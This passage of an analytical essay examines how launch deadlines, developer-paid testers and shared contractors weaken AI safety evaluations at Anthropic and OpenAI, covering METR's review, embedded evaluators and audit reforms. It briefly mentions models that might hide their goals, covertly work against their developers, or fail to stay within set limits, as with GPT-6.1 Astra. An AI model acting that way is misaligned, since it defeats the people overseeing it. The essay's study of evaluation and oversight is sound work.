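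The report also improved with more time. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions during the first review, which settled several objections. It then revised the text, and in the second review METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. Some of these issues concerned missing explanations that Anthropic might have supplied with a few more weeks of work before publication. But in March METR still objected that Anthropic had little convincing evidence of what the model could not do, and answering more questions would not have made up for the missing tests.

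METR had good access to documents, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It ran no new tests for the review but used results it had collected for other purposes. Its agreement let Anthropic veto publication, which METR wants to end in future. Anthropic's checks led METR to reword one minor point. With GPT-5.6 Sol, too, METR had to rely partly on the developer's own scores.

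METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews and have people check the models' work. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade some of its scenarios for Opus 4.6. If two models from the same developer share a blind spot, the grader may miss what the tested model does wrong.

### Later cards that build on earlier ones

Anthropic published its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, at least 11 days after the card for Opus 4.6. Because Sonnet was not its most capable model, Anthropic gave it only a preliminary assessment based on automated tests. Sonnet performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6 on these tests, so the company released it with the same safeguards. The alignment tests were somewhat less extensive, and Anthropic wrote a short analysis instead of a full sabotage report. That analysis applied the argument for Opus 4.6 to Sonnet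 4.6 eight days before METR returned its first comments on the argument. The new card's table of contents lists no section on time pressure.

Other cards in 2026 use the same kind of comparison. Anthropic argued in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In June it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 was behind its Opus and Mythos models, and in July it compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5. The method is sensible, since a weaker model with the same safeguards should add little danger, and it frees staff time for the strongest models. A new model can still compare unfavourably in some respects. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

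The comparison works only if Anthropic judged the stronger model correctly and the tests rank the two models in the right order. Tests that both models nearly pass cannot rank them well. METR doubted a similar inference about the models' goals. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because it resembled Opus 4.5, and METR replied that training had plausibly changed too much for the older model's behaviour to give strong reassurance.

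Time pressure came up again with Claude Opus 4.7. According to the technology site allthings.how, Anthropic gave a nearly finished draft of its alignment assessment to Mythos Preview for review. The comments described the work as assembled under time pressure, with some questions about evaluation awareness still open and less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. A language model can produce plausible criticism of almost any document, so the comments would be weak evidence on their own, but Anthropic said it broadly agreed with them.

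Anthropic has also tried setting aside time for tests before its own staff use a model. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unsigned wiki page and a weak source, describes a 24-hour period in which a team ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel before the company allowed the model into internal tools such as Claude Code. If the account is right, Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic reserved this time, though a day is very short for elicitation.

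thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model but wrote that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. By the time Opus 5 arrived, Anthropic could compare it with Fable 5, so the harder judgement had already fallen on Fable 5.

### Assuming that the model is dangerous

A developer that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability can take precautions as if the model has it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. It applied ASL-3 protections, the third level of its safeguards against misuse and theft, without first establishing that the model had this ability. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out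 tasks for its user, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions are the best evidence that release pressure does not always lead developers to falsely claim that a model lacks an ability. They also show that caution need not delay a launch. A developer whose safeguards are ready can release a model on time without first determining exactly what it can do, and may save time by doing so. The remaining risk is that the safeguards do not work, and a hurried team can overrate them as easily as it can underrate a model's abilities. CAISI and AISI included ASL-3 safeguards in their assessments of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was not relying only on its own tests.

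Anthropic kept its claim that Opus 4.6 fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold, though it called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also adopted the two measures that crossing the threshold would have required: ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written argument about the risks from a model with harmful goals. That argument became the sabotage risk report, which Anthropic published on 10 February, after it had released the model. The report also depends on claims of inability, including the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, so the precaution replaced one uncertain inability argument with others.

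Anthropic was less cautious about CBRN-4 than about AI R&D-4. It wrote that its case was "less clear" than it would like and that substantial uncertainty remained, but it kept the inability argument and did not move to the stronger ASL-4 safeguards. The evidence may justify the difference, since biologists using Opus 4.6 had far more critical failures than the pass mark allowed, whereas the model had passed most of the automated tests for AI R&D-4. The work required may also have played a part, because the AI R&D-4 measures involved little beyond a report, while ASL-4 would have required new protections. The card does not give enough information to tell which mattered more.

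## Attempts to separate testing from the launch date

A developer can launch on time by taking precautions against abilities it could not rule out, but this adds no time for testing. Other remedies change the testing itself by bringing in new testers, changing who chooses and pays them, setting rules about time, or making a launch easier to postpone. Most of these remedies address either release pressure or shared blind spots and do little about the other.

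### Challengers inside and outside the company

Barrett and colleagues propose reviewing a safety case in stages. The company first picks a team that includes cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. The team then looks for flaws in its own argument in regular sessions. In one exercise, the pre-mortem, members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Experts from the same company who did not help to build the case then challenge it, and outside organisations do the same afterwards. After each stage, the team revises the argument and records any doubts that it could not remove.

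Barrett and colleagues say that people who write a safety case for their own product tend to argue for the conclusion they want. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because the prosecutor is biased the other way. The comparison holds only if the judge has no stake in the verdict, but in an AI company the judge is often the chief executive, who may want the launch more than anyone else.

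Staged review mainly addresses shared blind spots. It does little about release pressure, because the outside challengers come last and lose the most time if earlier stages overrun. Similarly, METR and Apollo Research began work on GPT-4o only after its release. A developer could reduce the problem by sending challengers its threat list, tasks and pass marks months ahead.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist that covers whether the developer has allowed enough time. In their example, a team consults safety engineers at another company and then doubles its estimate of how long it will take to validate a scoring rule. Such advice is useful only if the launch date can move. They support outside review with practitioners' reports, such as the missile-defence anecdote, and the opinion of some surveyed experts that safety cases could otherwise become a "box-checking exercise", but they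 cite no comparison of safety cases written with and without challengers.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside testers have often received a model shortly before its release, so they have had to work during the most hurried weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a final version come too late for dangers that arise while a company's own staff use the model. Apollo calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.

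In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month the two companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both companies have since begun this work, on different terms.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions,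 which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings. These terms improve on those of METR's earlier review of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic could have blocked METR from publishing.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two developers.

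| Evaluator and host | Staff and time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited access | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
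| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

An evaluator who stays for months can begin work before the rush to launch. METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was not tied to the release of a particular model. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which is relevant to the AI R&D threshold that Anthropic had judged partly by surveying 16 employees.

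The assessments at OpenAI do not test most inability arguments. They cover the alignment of models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use, so they do not check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. SecureBio's work at Anthropic does concern weapons, but it is a review of a report the company had already written.

### What the evaluators may hear and say

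In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, tells NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have "very narrow scopes". She says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who gets in touch. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

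These limits make release pressure harder to detect. Transcripts and score tables seldom show that a team skipped a check because the launch was close. Outsiders learned of GPT-4o's compressed schedule because employees described it. An evaluator who meets only approved staff is less likely to hear such an account.

Even if Apollo hears a complaint from an employee, it may be unable to report it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, Apollo explains that it cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee's complaint may be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI some control over the publication of the kind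 of evidence that would embarrass it most.

The programme also began amid distrust. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had both co-written papers on safety cases, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened staff are less likely to report rushed work.

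Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but doubts that the arrangement meets Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

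An evaluator cannot stop a release just by publishing a finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if findings carry little weight in decisions. METR has at least shown that it will disagree in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. The February report is separate from the sabotage report, whose overall conclusion METR accepted.

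### Who chooses and pays the tester

The best evidence on independence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different system. For two years, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technical staff repeated some of the measurements as a check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

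Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, while repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was over the limit, they had passed 52 of every 59 plants that broke it. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report, because a plant over the limit was nearly as likely to get one as a plant that obeyed it.

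Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements or the bonus. It also did not test release pressure, since no plant was waiting to launch a product. It does show that auditors who depend on the companies they inspect can all err in the same direction, even if they work for separate firms. Hiring three testers instead of one would not remove that common cause if all three depend on the developer's goodwill.

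AI developers still choose their reviewers. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but it directly pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this sort. Boeing likewise paid the staff who certified its aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

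Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes the most direct financial tie. OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. A company can decline to invite back an evaluator whose first report is harsh, and a group that specialises in studying frontier models can do little of its work without them.

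Under a closer copy of the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, and another body would assign testers and pay them from it. Checking the testers' work would be harder than in Gujarat, because a second team of AI evaluators might need weeks to repeat an assessment, while a second technician can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Better incentives would also do less for evaluators who are honestly mistaken than for the auditors in Gujarat, who were misreporting something they could measure.

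### Required testing time and yearly audits

Developers mostly decide when to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal teams, to be used "where appropriate". A rule about testing time would directly address release pressure, provided that developers couldn't waive it as a launch approached.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to separating testing from the launch date. Developers can sign it to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act, though Meta declined. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories commit to giving their evaluation teams adequate time, staff, computing power and engineering support, which includes looking for software bugs and refusals. These resources are much of what a hurried team lacks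 for subclaims 4 and 5, which cover running the tests and elicitation.

The word "adequate" is open to interpretation. A company might sincerely consider a week adequate for a model that resembles its previous one, as OpenAI's representative did for GPT-4o. The Code still has some effect, because a signatory must be able to defend its choice to the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on these models.

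The Code also calls for qualified independent external evaluators as well as internal teams. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. That is about four weeks, far longer than the nine days GPT-4o's testers reportedly had, so a developer that took the clause seriously would have to start looking well before its model was ready.

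Both exceptions are practical but have drawbacks. The exception for similar models saves scarce effort, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment, as can happen when Anthropic compares a new Claude model with an older one. The exception for a failed search removes the outside check when evaluators are busiest, for instance when several companies launch in the same month. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty, but it decides for itself how much.

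Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of developers. Because the audits follow a yearly schedule, a launch date puts little pressure on the auditor. They are too infrequent to hold back an individual model, since developers now release new ones every few months and an audit might come after three or four of them. By comparing a year's launches, though, an auditor could find habits that nobody can learn about from one system card, such as always ending elicitation on the eve of release. This would require reading the logs and talking to testers. Otherwise, an annual audit could become as superficial as the review in which QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without opening the reports.

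### When a launch date gives way

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, the company feared that hackers could use the model to outpace the people defending computer systems. It also held back some internal work on Astra while it strengthened its controls. It began releasing the model to selected customers in early September. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

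These decisions are good evidence that a company under intense competition will sometimes delay a launch. But in both cases the company already had bad news about the model. An inability argument can fail without any such warning, when hurried tests miss a capability and nobody sees a reason to wait. It would be stronger evidence if a company postponed a launch because its results were incomplete, with no sign yet of danger.

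The August delay also came at an unusual time, when OpenAI had just disclosed a serious security failure during its own testing and 15 Republican state attorneys general had told the company that it might have broken the law. Going ahead on schedule would also have been commercially risky, so the same doubts might have had less influence in a calmer month.

Both companies have also written rules that take competition into account. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

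Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy instead commits Anthropic to publishing roadmaps and risk reports. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the change to mean that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

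The argument for such clauses depends on how much harm an additional dangerous model would cause. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model gives up revenue and influence for little benefit. But if the existing model is expensive, unreliable or closely monitored, another would give attackers something new. Two developers with similar clauses could also each cite the other's model as a reason to relax their rules in turn, without either having intended to.

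With such a clause, a rival's launch can affect an assessment in two ways. It may persuade managers to shorten the testing window, and it may also weaken the rule for what the company does if the tests find something. The weaker rule could make the assessment more accurate, because evaluators who know that a high score will not necessarily stop the release have less reason to avoid one. But the company would also have less obligation to act on the result.

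### One contractor for several developers

A contractor that tests models for several developers can make the same mistake for all of them, even though outside contractors are supposed to provide an independent view. In 2026 Meta and Anthropic each disclosed security incidents that occurred during cyber tests involving Irregular, the company that had worked with AISI on the token-budget experiment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta blamed Irregular for wrongly allowing internet access in a test, and that Anthropic traced three incidents to the same misconfiguration. Irregular said it had resolved the problems and was developing new standards for running such tests safely.

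Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, attributed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to the companies "not taking the time to do things well". Haste may have contributed, but it does not explain why tests for two developers with different staff and launch schedules had the same faulty setting. The shared contractor is the simpler explanation. A longer testing window would have helped only if someone had used it to check the configuration.

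The fault was in the security of the test environment, so it is not direct evidence that anyone underestimated a model. It could still distort scores, because a model with unintended internet access can look up answers. An evaluator might take agreement between two companies' results as confirmation, even though both came from the same setup.

A few evaluation groups are now in a similar position. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio reviews Anthropic's account of biological risks and has tested OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before release. If either group overlooks a way of eliciting a dangerous ability, the outside check could fail at two leading developers at once. But a group that works with several companies can notice that one has stopped elicitation earlier than the others, which no internal team could know.

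Common standards also have benefits and limits. SecureBio says it tests versions of a model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Testing this way directly helps support subclaim 6, that the result holds for the released version. However, a test with the safeguards switched on cannot by itself support an inability argument.

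### Delay, secrecy and too few testers

Any remedy that adds checking time can delay a product. Astra's delay lasted roughly four weeks, and a company that waits while its rivals do not may lose customers. Developers can avoid part of the delay by preparing the threats, tasks and pass marks early. A fixed testing window that opens only when training ends would protect time for the remaining work, but it would push back the launch each time the company decides to train the model a little more.

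Confidentiality limits how far outsiders can check the evaluators. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can see which kinds of evidence METR could not discuss, but they cannot assess that evidence for themselves. According to a person familiar with past negotiations quoted by Reuters, the underlying difficulty is that information a company regards as a trade secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

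Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, the full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see all the evidence. Transluce can also take disputes about access to the committee. However, the committee has its own interest in the outcome because it oversees the company's safety work and, according to OpenAI, reviewed the evaluation results for o1's launch in 2024.

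The shortage of qualified testers may be the hardest constraint to relax. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and quotes Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for their work. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years, and covers one family of risks at one company. METR has another six people at Anthropic. Random assignment of the kind used in Gujarat would change little while the same few groups remain the main candidates for every assessment.
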